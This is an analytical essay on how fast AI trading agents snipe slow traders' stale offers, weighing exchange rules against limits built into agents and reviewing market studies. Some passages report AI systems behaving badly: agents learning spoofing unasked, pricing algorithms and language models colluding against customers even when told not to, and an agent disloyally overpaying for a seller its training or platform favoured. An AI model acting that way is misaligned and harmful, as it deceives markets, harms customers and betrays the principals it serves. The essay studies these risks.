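The auction also has to keep orders secret. Anyone who could see the sealed orders, or choose which ones to include, could profit from them at no risk. Many blockchains already handle transactions in batches, but whoever assembles a batch decides the order of the transactions inside it. Aldridge describes the resulting profit as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to end.

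### Delays and fees already in use

Exchanges have mostly chosen smaller changes. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. If a cancellation is delayed as long as the order racing against it, the same trader still wins. The delay mainly helps customers who ask IEX to keep their orders tied to the best price in the market, because IEX can update those orders while a sniper's order is still waiting.

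A taker delay holds orders that would trade at once but lets cancellations straight through. Kraken's *Maker Protection* describes one that the crypto exchange introduced on September 24, 2026, and extended in October to a total of 171 of its futures markets. The delay lasts 20 milliseconds and applies to all customers. Kraken left out its ten most heavily traded perpetuals (futures with no expiry date) to avoid slowing takers there.

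Polymarket holds such orders for 250 milliseconds in selected crypto and finance contracts, and for a separately set time in some live sports contracts. The 250-millisecond delay doesn't help Ruth if she cancels by hand, because the agent's order still trades after 0.55 seconds and her cancellation takes four. It would help her a lot if a program cancelled for her. Against nine equally fast agents, the program would win one race in ten without the delay and every race with it.

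A delay also gives takers a way to cheat. A trader could send an order, watch the price for a quarter of a second and cancel if it moved the wrong way. Polymarket doesn't allow cancellations during the wait, and on Kraken a cancelled order still trades whatever it can when the wait ends. A trader could also put their own offer in front of the waiting order, so that the exchange's ban on trading with oneself would cancel the order. Kraken now cancels the offer instead and lets the waiting order through. It also sets aside the money for an order when the wait begins. Polymarket checks the balance again at the end and rejects the order if the check fails, so a taker who emptied the account in time could apparently escape the trade, unless Polymarket blocks this some other way.

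The delay can also hurt ordinary customers. A stop order, which sells automatically if the price falls to a set level, counts as a taker when it triggers. Kraken warns that in a quiet market the order may wait noticeably longer than 20 milliseconds.

Polymarket has also tried fees. Bots had been comparing its fifteen-minute crypto contracts with prices on the big crypto exchanges and buying whenever Polymarket's prices lagged. Chepkova reports in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (2026) that at least one wallet made thousands of such trades in a month and almost always won. In January 2026 Polymarket began charging takers a fee in these contracts. The fee is highest when the odds are near even, at about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract, or 1.6 cents. Polymarket pays the proceeds to makers every day.

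The fee should stop snipes that gain less than 1.6 cents a contract, though not one that gains eight. It also falls on the casual customer who taps "up" because of a hunch. In the model of Budish and colleagues, it would achieve even less. If a maker receives a fee f on each sale, it earns s + f from an ordinary buyer and loses J − s − f to a sniper, so breaking even requires

s + f = J ÷ (n + 1).

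Competing makers would cut their margin by the amount of the fee, so buyers and snipers would both pay the same total as before. A fee changes that total only if it is larger than the margin makers would otherwise charge. Bots also kept trading after the fee was introduced. In Armani's data, which begin about six weeks later, automated addresses accounted for 62% of taker volume in the fifteen-minute contracts.

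### When the maker is a professional

Taker delays protect market makers, which on many exchanges are trading firms. Crypto.com's prediction market delays customers' sports bets by three seconds, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025), it exempts market makers, who are often professional traders. Sharecafe's *Crypto.com Imposes Betting Delay for Some Users* reports that Kalshi, another prediction market, has proposed a similar delay to regulators.

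The rule exists because a fan in the stadium sees the goal before a market-making firm does, and can buy at the old price while the firm's data are still on the way. The fan then has the same advantage over the firm that the agent has over Ruth. If it is wrong to snipe Ruth, it seems consistent to have some sympathy for the firm, which faces the same loss from every spectator with a phone. But the firm can spread that loss over all its customers by widening its prices, which Ruth can't easily do.

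Crypto.com's exemption for market makers is harder to defend. Kraken and Polymarket decide which orders to delay by what the order would do, whereas Crypto.com decides by who sent it. Suppose Ruth has a standing offer on a football contract when a team scores. Other customers' bids wait three seconds, but as Bloomberg Law describes the rule, a market maker who saw the goal first could apparently take her offer at once, so the delay wouldn't protect her from the traders most likely to react before she does.

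Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Crypto.com Hiring Sports Market Maker to Trade Against Customers* (2025) reported that the company was recruiting a trader for its own market-making team. If that team also avoids the delay, the company will profit from a waiting time that it sets.

The next table shows how late Ruth's cancellation would still be if each delay applied to her contract and the agent counted as a customer.

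| Delay | Who waits | Ruth is late by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 3.7 seconds |
| Kraken, 20 milliseconds | Every taker | 3.68 seconds |
| Polymarket, 250 milliseconds | Every taker | 3.45 seconds |
| Crypto.com, 3 seconds | Customers, but not market makers | 0.7 seconds |

Delaying every order that accepts a posted price by four seconds would protect a slow trader whose own posted price is out of date. But it would also give professional market makers four seconds to withdraw their prices whenever an ordinary customer tried to buy on fresh news, so customers would often find that the prices on their screens weren't available.

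### A simulated market with slow traders

Chen and colleagues tested batch clearing in a simulated prediction market, with contracts on whether a dataset would be released within twelve days. Of the thirty simulated participants, ten had strong agents trading for them, ten had weak agents, and ten were slow traders who traded for themselves and acted in only 30% of the rounds. A subsidised automatic market maker supplied the prices. Under continuous trading, the agents always went before the slow traders in each round, while under batch clearing, everyone's orders in a round traded together at one price.

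Across 40 simulated worlds, batch clearing turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into an average gain of 9.2. It also brought prices closer to what the available evidence justified. Without the slow traders, the two rules gave the same results.

The agents in those runs followed formulas. In six further worlds, the researchers instead had two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, read news items about the datasets and estimate the probabilities. Batch clearing still improved the market's overall score, which rewards accurate prices and penalises wrongly settled contracts, but it no longer protected the slow traders, whose profit fell by 0.83, give or take 0.63, compared with continuous trading. The researchers think Claude's estimates were more moderate than the formulas', so the agents didn't push prices far before the slow traders arrived. If that is right, batching had little harm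 left to prevent. The fall is small, and the researchers regard this part as a pilot because it covers only six worlds.

We can't conclude much about Ruth's loss from either result. The slow traders in the simulation were takers who arrived after the price had moved, and none of them had a standing offer for an agent to snipe. The simulation also gave the agents a head start in the continuous market, so the large gain in the first runs comes partly from that assumption. The researchers asked each model for its estimates once and reused the answers under both rules, so Claude had no chance to learn that speed was profitable under only one of them.

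### Market rules and the alignment of agents

In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, depends in a market partly on the rules for entering and matching orders. Alignment work usually changes the AI system itself. An agent that adapts to a continuous order book may learn to race, to delay or to withdraw its offers when others need them, because doing so is profitable there. Its developer can train it to behave better, but Inverso and colleagues think such training may not be enough if the rules reward the behaviour.

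Chen and colleagues make a similar argument from machine learning. Some developers now train language models directly on trading profits, so the market's rules determine what the training rewards. Training in a continuous market rewards a model for being early, whereas training in a batch auction rewards it for judging the price well. The trained model may carry those habits to other markets.

Inverso and colleagues would like exchanges to write their matching rules as formal models, so that people can prove properties of the rules instead of only running simulations, which cover just some of the ways a market could go. They separate properties that follow from the rules alone, such as trades respecting the stated priority, from behaviour that depends on how traders respond, such as sniping. For a batch auction, for example, one could prove that shuffling arrival times within an interval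 never changes who trades or at what price, but not that traders won't find some other advantage.

Their paper contains no experiment, but Kraken's instructions illustrate its point about adaptation. Kraken had to back its 20-millisecond delay with rules about cancelling and trading with oneself, and with a cap of 500 waiting orders per customer to stop traders from keeping a ladder of them in play. People and ordinary scripts would look for the loopholes these rules close, and agents that can read the documentation presumably will too.

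Market rules have one clear advantage over limits that a developer builds into its own model: they bind everyone on the exchange. A mandatory delay would apply to the plain scripts that dominate Polymarket's short crypto contracts as well as to every customer's agent, so an agent that waited would not simply leave the profit to a rival.

But a batch auction protects Ruth only if the agents bid against each other. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Riemer and others in which language models playing pricing games came to cooperate at their customers' expense, even when instructed not to. The two agents that wanted her contracts might run on the same model and reason in the same way. If each concluded that a bid of $0.53 would be enough as long as the other bid no more, then even with the exchange following its rules, Ruth would lose $7 instead of $2.

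## The case for limits built into the agent

Most exchanges still match orders one at a time, so most agents trade in markets that reward whoever comes first. The company that built an agent's model, or the broker that offers the agent to customers, could still stop it from taking Ruth's offer. People who favour such a limit can accept that the exchange was right to allow the trade. They argue that a builder is responsible for what its product does whatever the exchange permits, particularly when the product chooses its own methods and works for thousands of customers at once.

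### What an agent might do unasked

In 2017, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, and Uday Rajan, a business professor, both at the University of Michigan, used trading agents as a test case for controlling AI more generally. They argued that more capable agents will take the initiative more broadly, so people will have to draw clearer legal and ethical boundaries and develop norms and enforcement to match. Their main cases were arbitrage and spoofing, which they also discuss at length in an interview with Philosophical Disquisitions, *Wellman and Rajan on the Ethics of Automated Trading* (2017).

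*Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) ranks what an arbitrage program might do, from mildest to most aggressive. The first and last examples below come from *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute.

| Level | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds price gaps and trades on them | Buys a share for $30 in one market and sells it for $32 in another |
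| 2 | Moves prices to widen the gaps | Spoofing |
| 3 | Creates new gaps | Launches new financial products, or deliberately splits up trading |
| 4 | Subverts the market | Hacks an account to report an event that never happened |

Wellman illustrates the second level with a trading record from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A trader bid for 17 lots (standard-sized batches) at 115.86, then offered to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices. This made it look as if a lot of selling was coming. Somebody sold the trader the 17 lots, and the trader cancelled the large offers. The trader then did the same in reverse and sold the 17 lots at 115.88. The sequence took 0.609 seconds.

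An agent could move from the first level to the second without being told to. According to Kumar, Wellman worries that a program looking for price gaps may learn by itself that misleading orders produce them. Its owner may only have told it to "trade the news". Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, introduce Wellman and Rajan's paper by noting that regulators already struggle to tell innovation from manipulation. They add that it is unclear what would count as an intention in an autonomous program. If neither the owner nor the program meant to deceive anyone, a rule against intentional deception may apply to nobody, and only the builder could have ruled the behaviour out beforehand.

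Ruth's loss belongs at the first level, because the agent didn't mislead her. Wellman, like Budish and colleagues, blames the speed race on continuous trading. So the argument about initiative supports limits on manipulation much more directly than limits on sniping. A limit on something that the exchange allows and that deceives nobody needs another justification, such as the number of accounts that one model can serve.

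### One rule for many accounts

If Marek, the professional who trades by hand, gives up sniping, the market has one fewer sniper, but if a developer builds the same decision into its model, every account that runs on the model stops sniping at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper about the danger of many clients' agents selling at the same moment, studies a setting in which millions of retail clients rely on agents built on the same few models. Claude is available on nine of the ten major trading platforms that accept agents, which suggests that retail trading may be moving toward that setting.

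A developer's rule works like an agreement among the owners of all those accounts, who have never met and would each be tempted to break a real one. Suppose a thousand accounts that use the same model are watching Ruth's offer. Only one can win the $8, so each gives up an average of 0.8 cents by staying out. In return, the other 999 accounts won't snipe any offers its owner posts. When one of the developer's customers snipes another, the $8 only moves from one customer to the other, so banning this costs them nothing as a group. The group loses only the profit from sniping outsiders such as Ruth.

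Scale also makes mistakes larger. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes a warning from Gary Gensler, former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that traders who take the same signal from one base model may move together. A badly designed limit could make this worse. If a developer told every agent to wait exactly five seconds after a headline, thousands of orders that would have been spread out would arrive at once.

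### Losing without noticing

Ruth knew she had lost a race because she was looking for the cancel button when it happened. Other people who deal with a better agent may not realise anything has happened, so they can't complain or take their business elsewhere. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026).

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent with a $100 budget then bargained for them on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody could step in once the bargaining started. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

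Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know which copy was real or how the copies differed. The last column below gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

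| Outcome | Difference when Opus replaced Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The average item sold for about $20, so using Haiku, the weaker model, cost people roughly an eighth of the price. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Yet on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, but this split could easily be due to chance.

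Project Deal tested the models' strength but not their speed, since its Slack channel gave agents turns in random order and none could gain by replying sooner. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues. Still, people lost an eighth of the price and thought the deal was fair. In a prediction market, an ordinary buyer pays 80 cents more per hundred contracts because market makers have widened their prices to cover sniping. That buyer is in a similar position, with even less chance of noticing the loss.

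Some owners told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid. Aggressive sellers got higher prices mostly because they had set higher asking prices to begin with. This is a weak reason to put responsibility on the builder, because "never take an offer within five seconds of an announcement" is a much plainer instruction than "negotiate hard". The agents were good at following plain instructions, including one owner's request to talk like a cowboy down on his luck.

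*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) comes closer to testing speed. It had AI buyers choose among businesses' proposals in a simulated market. Every model strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first one every time, so a seller could do better by answering quickly than by offering more. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues think that personal assistants may end up in "high-frequency negotiation", with each user wanting an agent that bargains faster than the others. They cite evidence that better assistants already win better deals, and expect the gap to widen as agents deal with each other more often. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users of weaker agents lose significant sums to stronger ones.

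### If another agent takes the offer

A limit on one agent may only change who takes Ruth's contracts, so how much it helps her depends on who else is watching. Suppose the agent spots her stale offer and leaves it alone, but m equally fast agents each independently watch her contract 30% of the time. Ruth keeps her contracts only if none of them is watching, which has a probability of 0.7^m.

| Other agents that might be watching | Average cost to the principal of holding back | Average benefit to Ruth |
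|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 1 | $6.80 | $5.60 |
| 3 | $5.07 | $2.74 |
| 9 | $2.59 | $0.32 |

With nine other agents present, the principal gives up $2.59, of which Ruth gets 32 cents and the other agents' owners get the rest. Agents built on rival models may well have found the same trade. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If such models also tend to get the same things right, a company that restrains its agents will often leave the contracts to another company's customers.

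Someone who thinks that sniping wrongs Ruth can reject this argument, just as we'd reject a pickpocket's excuse that another thief would have taken the wallet. But a developer that adopts a limit to protect people like Ruth has to care whether it does protect them, which requires covering a large share of the snipers. Here is her average loss from a piece of good news if ten agents each watch her contract 30% of the time and some of them adopt the limit.

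| Agents still sniping | Ruth's average loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | $7.77 |
| 9 | $7.68 |
| 5 | $6.66 |
| 1 | $2.40 |
| 0 | $0 |

If one small developer stops its model from sniping, she saves nine cents, and she saves only $1.11 even if half the agents stop. If a dominant developer's model runs nine of the ten agents, the same limit would save her more than $5. But the one remaining sniper would then earn an average of $2.40 per announcement, three times the 78 cents that each of the ten earned before. Customers who want to snipe would therefore have a good reason to get around the limit by switching to that agent's model or writing a plain script that no developer's limit covers.

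### When rivals can hold back together

Developers and trading firms might agree to hold back if sniping hurt them as well. Take two firms whose agents post offers and also snipe. Each earns $4 a day from ordinary buyers. Once a day, each firm's offer goes stale and the other can take $8 from it, but only with a fast data feed that costs $3 a day. One firm's daily earnings are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival snipes |
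|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | $4 | −$4 |
| Firm snipes | $9 | $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns $5 more by sniping, whatever its rival does, so both snipe and earn $1 each, although they would earn $4 each if both held back. If only one holds back, it loses $4 and its rival earns $9.

If the firms meet every day, each can threaten to snipe for good once the other does. A firm that cheats gains $5 today and then loses $3 on every later day. Write d for the chance that there will be another day. Holding back pays if

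5 ≤ 3 × d ÷ (1 − d), which means d ≥ 5/8.

That condition isn't hard to meet, but it assumes the victim notices the cheating at once. If the cheating goes unnoticed for n days, the condition becomes d^n ≥ 5/8.

Kokabisaghi, Dorsman and Pauwels (2019), in *To snipe or not to snipe, that's the question!*, analyse a bargain of this kind among fast firms that may each turn out to be the market maker. The firms agree to snipe only some of the time, which benefits them only if they dislike losses enough. In one example, sniping at every chance is better for them unless they weigh a loss at least about two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain. In a simulation with five firms, one that secretly sniped every time more than doubled its average payoff and pushed the other four from a small gain into a small loss.

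The firms in this model can't see who entered a race, so an honest firm can judge only from its own results. Kokabisaghi and colleagues propose a running statistical test that checks after each round whether those results look more like honest play or cheating. In one simulated run, it caught a cheat after about 115 rounds. If the two firms in the table needed 115 days to catch each other, they would hold back only when each day had more than a 99.6% chance of being followed by another.

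A deal like this would do little for Ruth, because the firms hold back to protect their own offers and she can't retaliate. A dominant developer is better placed to limit sniping, because its customers are on both sides of many trades. In the same example, if nobody else is racing and a share c of the stale offers belongs to the developer's own customers, each snipe earns those customers as a group $8 × (1 − c) and costs them $3 for the feed. Once c is above five-eighths, a ban leaves them better off, even without counting Ruth. No developer's customers are likely to make up that much of an open exchange soon.

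### Why a speed race is not a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the speed race isn't a norm, although it can look like a custom that newcomers are entitled to follow when every fast firm behaves the same way. They propose three tests for a norm. Members of the group must come to behave alike. They must sustain the behaviour by influencing one another, which rules out animals that all drink at the only water source. And similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviour, as countries do when they choose which side of the road to drive on.

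The race passes the first two tests, since firms invest in speed only because their rivals do, but it fails the third. Microwave links soon overtook the $300 million cable between Chicago and New York, cutting the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds. No continuous market has settled on a slower speed, because the first firm to invest in more speed would end any general restraint. Since competition forces firms to be fast, a firm's speed is no evidence of whether traders approve of it.

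Anagnou and Salge contrast this with pricing algorithms studied by Calvano and colleagues. In simulations, the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. Across a thousand runs of the same simulation, they settled on many different prices. Trading firms, by contrast, cannot punish each other for being fast.

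Kokabisaghi and colleagues describe one sanction, in which everyone goes back to sniping, but it punishes the honest firms along with the cheat. A norm of restraint would need someone who can see which account took a stale offer and penalize that account. Ruth can't do either. The exchange knows whose order arrived, and a broker knows which of its customers' agents sent it. A broker could disconnect agents that snipe, and an exchange could charge them more, but both earn money from active traders, and a broker that acted alone would lose customers to one that didn't.

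A group that can punish its members can also enforce a bad norm. The pricing algorithms used price wars to punish undercutting, which kept prices high for customers. Agents that learned to punish each other for sniping could also learn to punish outbidding, and Ruth would lose the protection that a batch auction gives her.

### Loyalty to the principal

The agent that leaves Ruth's offer alone gives up money its principal could lawfully have had. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as brokers and buyers, who owe their principals a duty of loyalty under US law. It describes a user who asks an AI agent for a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one, because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours such causes. A human agent who did this would have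 breached the duty of loyalty, and Riedl and Desai think the AI agent's developer might be liable. They conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal except where loyalty would break the law. By that standard, an agent should snipe Ruth wherever sniping is legal.

But the duty depends on what the principal has agreed to. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the rule that an agent may not use gaps in its instructions to serve itself or a third party without the principal's consent. The buyer of the phonograph never learned that there was a cheaper one, whereas someone who had chosen an agent advertised as buying only from humane sellers would have no complaint. Similarly, a developer that announces its limit before the customer signs up isn't exploiting a gap in the customer's instructions.

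Agency law doesn't require the limit, either. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law deals with third parties as well as with the agent and the principal. But the protections described in that paper and by Riedl and Desai mainly let the third party know whom it is dealing with and hold that person to the bargain. They don't help Ruth, because she has been paid.

Disclosure answers the loyalty objection only if the customer learns what the limit costs. A customer told that the agent "trades responsibly" wouldn't know that it waits five seconds after an announcement before taking an offer. If waiting costs $2.59 each time, as in the case with nine other agents, and the situation arises twenty times a month, the customer gives up about $52 a month, and the developer could say so. Customers should also have a real alternative. If Ruth didn't agree to be sniped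 because she never understood the odds, it would be odd to hold a customer to a clause on the fortieth page of the terms of service.

A developer could instead let customers turn the limit off. That would answer almost any version of the loyalty objection, but the customers keenest on sniping would be the first to turn it off, so it would mainly restrict people who were never going to snipe. A limit that nobody can turn off protects Ruth better but is harder to reconcile with loyalty to customers, unless they can easily move their money to an agent without one.

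Customers should also know who gains from the limit. A limit on sniping would make customers' orders worth more to the trading firms that buy them from brokers such as Robinhood, so a broker could adopt one to raise its own revenue and advertise it as fairness to people like Ruth. Riedl and Desai's phonograph example includes a second agent whose platform has secretly told it to favour certain sellers, and they regard that as disloyal too. A customer who would gladly give up $2.59 for Ruth's sake might feel differently if they learned that part of it had gone to the broker.

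## Whether fast trading leaves slower people worse off

Ruth's $8 loss and the extra 80 cents that an ordinary buyer pays are invented figures. The value of a limit on agents depends on how large such losses are in real markets, which economists have been measuring since exchanges first automated. Their results seem to conflict, since some found that automated trading made markets cheaper and others found that the fastest firms steadily profit at other traders' expense. Most of them compared fast machines with slightly slower ones, so there is much less evidence about people.

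### What races cost in London

A race happens when several traders go for the same quote at almost the same time and some of them fail. An ordinary record of an order book would show that an agent took Ruth's offer, but not that four other agents tried to take it and failed, so a researcher couldn't tell the race from any other trade. To identify races, Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for shares in the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The messages include orders that arrived after the offer they wanted had gone, and cancellations that came too late.

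Each company's shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races made up 22% of the trading volume, or 44% if messages up to three milliseconds apart count as part of the same race. The average prize was about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later. At £2 a race, 537 races a day in each of a hundred companies' shares come to roughly £27 million a year on one exchange.

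Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only about 42% of the offers that the winners took, so on balance money moved from everyone else to them. Four of the six did most of the sniping. The study groups everyone else together, including banks, smaller trading firms and individuals, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from individuals.

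A cost of one basis point, or a hundredth of one per cent, is $1 on a $10,000 trade.

| | Basis points | On a $10,000 trade |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread that takers paid | just over 3 | just over $3 |
| Race profits, averaged over all trading | 0.42 | 42 cents |
| Race profits, averaged over trading outside races | 0.53 | 53 cents |
| Spread that would remain without races | about 2.6 | about $2.60 |

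Removing the races would therefore cut the cost of trading by about 17%. This is less than the third of the spread that the same researchers attribute to sniping, because the one-third figure counts the whole price move in races, while the 17% is based on the sniper's profit after paying the spread. For example, when news lifts the value of Ruth's contracts from $0.51 to $0.60, the price moves nine cents against her, but she loses only eight because the agent pays her a one-cent margin.

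At 53 cents per $10,000, someone who makes ten trades of that size in a year pays about $5 because of races between fast traders. A pension fund that trades $50 billion pays about $2.7 million. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, assuming that other exchanges and other years are similar to London in autumn 2015.

The paper opens by quoting Michael Lewis, who wrote in *Flash Boys* that the market is rigged, and Bill Harts, who lobbied for high-frequency traders and called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. A cost of fifty cents on $10,000 fits neither description very well. It is too small to stop a sensible person from buying shares, but one trade in five helps to create it, so it isn't a myth.

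The average is also the wrong measure for someone in Ruth's position, because half a basis point of her $52 sale is about a quarter of a cent, and she lost $8. The method would probably miss her trade. If one agent takes her offer and nobody else tries, the only failed message is her own cancellation, which arrives 3.7 seconds later, far too late to count as part of a race. Many snipes may look like this in the thin markets where agents that read and reason have the most room to profit.

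### How automation narrowed the spread

The best-known evidence in favour of automated trading comes from the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, a specialist (the person responsible for trading in a particular share) had to update the published best prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began publishing a new quote automatically whenever its order book changed. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, describes how the exchange introduced the system to a few shares at a time. If spreads narrow in the shares that have switched but not in those still waiting, the likely cause is automation rather than something else affecting share prices that spring.

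Faster feedback encouraged more algorithmic trading, and spreads narrowed for the largest companies' shares. Market makers in those shares also lost less to better-informed traders, according to Hendershott and colleagues. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011) adds that quotes became more informative, while trades contributed less to price changes. This makes sense if market makers were using their new tools to update their quotes before anyone could trade against the old ones.

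Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, asked whether high-frequency traders push prices towards the right level or away from it. They separated lasting price changes from temporary errors. On average, the fast traders bought before lasting rises, sold before lasting falls and traded against the temporary errors, even on the most volatile days. Their trades predicted price changes a few seconds ahead.

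These findings don't contradict the London ones, partly because the studies compare different things. Hendershott and colleagues compared automated quotes with quotes that a person typed in, while Aquilina and colleagues compared automated markets with and without races. Suppose a $10,000 trade cost $9 (an invented figure) with manual quotes and costs $3.10 now. Automation has saved the buyer $5.90, and ending the races would save another 53 cents. Aquilina and colleagues say that electronic trading brought clear improvements, and that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. London's traders were competing over microseconds about a decade later, so those savings can't justify the races.

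The two findings can also describe the same trade. Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders made prices more accurate through orders that accepted other traders' standing offers, and that their own standing offers lost money to better-timed trades. When the agent buys Ruth's contracts at $0.52 and their value stays at $0.60, it has traded in the direction of a lasting price change. The purchase therefore counts as a benefit in a study of price accuracy and as an $8 loss in a study of makers' losses. Both are right, but neither measures the value of correcting the price 3.7 seconds sooner, which was about 30 cents by the earlier arithmetic.

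Later work suggests sniping is less central to what fast firms do. A summary of a talk at Imperial College London attributes 60–80% of the movement of new information into prices to high-frequency traders, mainly through their standing offers. The paper it describes, *Price Discovery without Trading*, concludes that fast firms don't mainly use their information to take slower traders' offers. But it also describes how a fast maker can hurt a slow one without trading with it. The fast maker moves its quote as soon as news arrives, which leaves the slow maker's old offer as the most attractive one in the market, and somebody takes it. Most people wouldn't blame an agent that only cancels its own offers in 300 milliseconds, but if every maker except Ruth uses one, hers is the only stale offer left to snipe.

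### What happened when it rained

The effect of speed is hard to measure because the fastest firms don't choose to slow down. But heavy rain or snow anywhere between Chicago and New York interrupts the microwave links that some firms use to send prices, and those firms lose their lead when they fall back on slower cable. *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) uses readings from 83 weather stations along the route to identify these interruptions in 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had microwave links. Heavy precipitation affected about a sixth of the 15-minute periods studied, and a typical episode lasted a little under an hour.

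They then examined up to 100 exchange-traded funds in New York, many of which follow the same indexes as futures contracts in Chicago. When it rained, makers in these funds lost less to better-timed trades, spreads narrowed and prices became less volatile. Makers' losses fell most in the funds with the tightest spreads. The cost of trading fell by more than makers' losses did, which suggests that makers who had stayed out of the market returned to compete.

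Bad weather might also affect trading by putting traders in a bad mood. To rule this out, Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only rain in Ohio, because every microwave route crosses the state but few traders work there. The results held.

In the winter of 2012–13, a microwave company switched from selling space on its network to firms that wanted to outpace their rivals to selling the latest prices to anyone who paid for a subscription. Trading costs and volatility fell again, this time permanently. In the published version, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) add that the lasting change also increased traders' gains from dealing with each other.

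Harts, the lobbyist, welcomed the study. On his reading, market quality suffered while only a few firms had microwave links and recovered once access was wide, so fast technology should be spread further. He is partly right, because the harm came from a gap in speed and disappeared when the gap did. But rain also closed the gap, by slowing the fastest firms, and that improved market quality too. The study therefore supports slowing the fastest traders as much as it supports speeding up everyone else. If access to AI agents were widespread, Ruth would have one of her own, but it wouldn't help her much against nine equally fast ones.

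The effect also depends on who buys the speed. A study of the Swedish market, which Shkilko and Sokolov discuss, found that market makers were the main customers for space beside the exchange's computers, and that spreads narrowed as a result, making trading cheaper. Between Chicago and New York, the fast firms mostly used their lead to take other people's offers, which widened spreads and made trading more expensive. A firm can use the same equipment for both purposes, so an exchange that sells speed has little control over how buyers use it.

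Simulations deserve less weight than the rain study, because researchers have to decide how simulated traders behave. Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, extended the Michigan simulation of an infinitely fast arbitrageur and confirmed its main results. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026), in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, tried to rebuild the model and could match its results only in broad outline. Many of its conclusions depended on the details of the rule for when simulated investors accept the best available price. Under another reasonable reading of that rule, splitting trading between two exchanges left investors better off in most experiments, whereas the original had found mixed effects.

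### People against algorithms in the laboratory

None of these studies followed individual people. The cleanest evidence about individuals comes from laboratory markets in which volunteers trade for real money against programs whose speed the experimenters control. A loss is due to speed if a few more seconds would have prevented it, but not if the person would have made the same bad trade with an hour to think. Ruth's loss was due to speed, because she had read the news and was reaching for the cancel button.

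In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) recruited 746 students at Wuhan University. Each student was either a buyer, with a private value for every unit, or a seller, with a private cost, and kept the difference between that figure and the price. They traded on an order book for eight rounds of two and a half minutes. In most of the markets, some of the traders were simple algorithms that started with a target profit on each unit and adjusted it in response to other people's trades. The fast version could act about once a second and the slow version about once every five seconds.

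One set of markets had equal numbers of people and algorithms on each side, and each person had an algorithm counterpart with exactly the same values or costs. Fast algorithms earned about 21% more than their human counterparts as buyers but less as sellers, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. People got 49.0% of the possible gains and the algorithms got 49.9%. When the algorithms were slow, people got 51.1% and the algorithms got 47.3%. People also learned, and the estimates imply that human buyers had caught up with the fast algorithms by the eighth and last round.

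The gains were split more unevenly when algorithms made up one whole side of the market. The next table shows the share of the possible gains that went to the sellers when they faced six human buyers.

| Number of sellers | Human sellers | Slow algorithms | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Two | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One | 76% | 86% | 33% |

Fast algorithms did much worse than people, even as monopolists. Slow algorithms did about as well as people, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Fast algorithms also did badly when the roles were reversed. Six fast buyers facing six human sellers got 17% of the gains, while the people got 79%.

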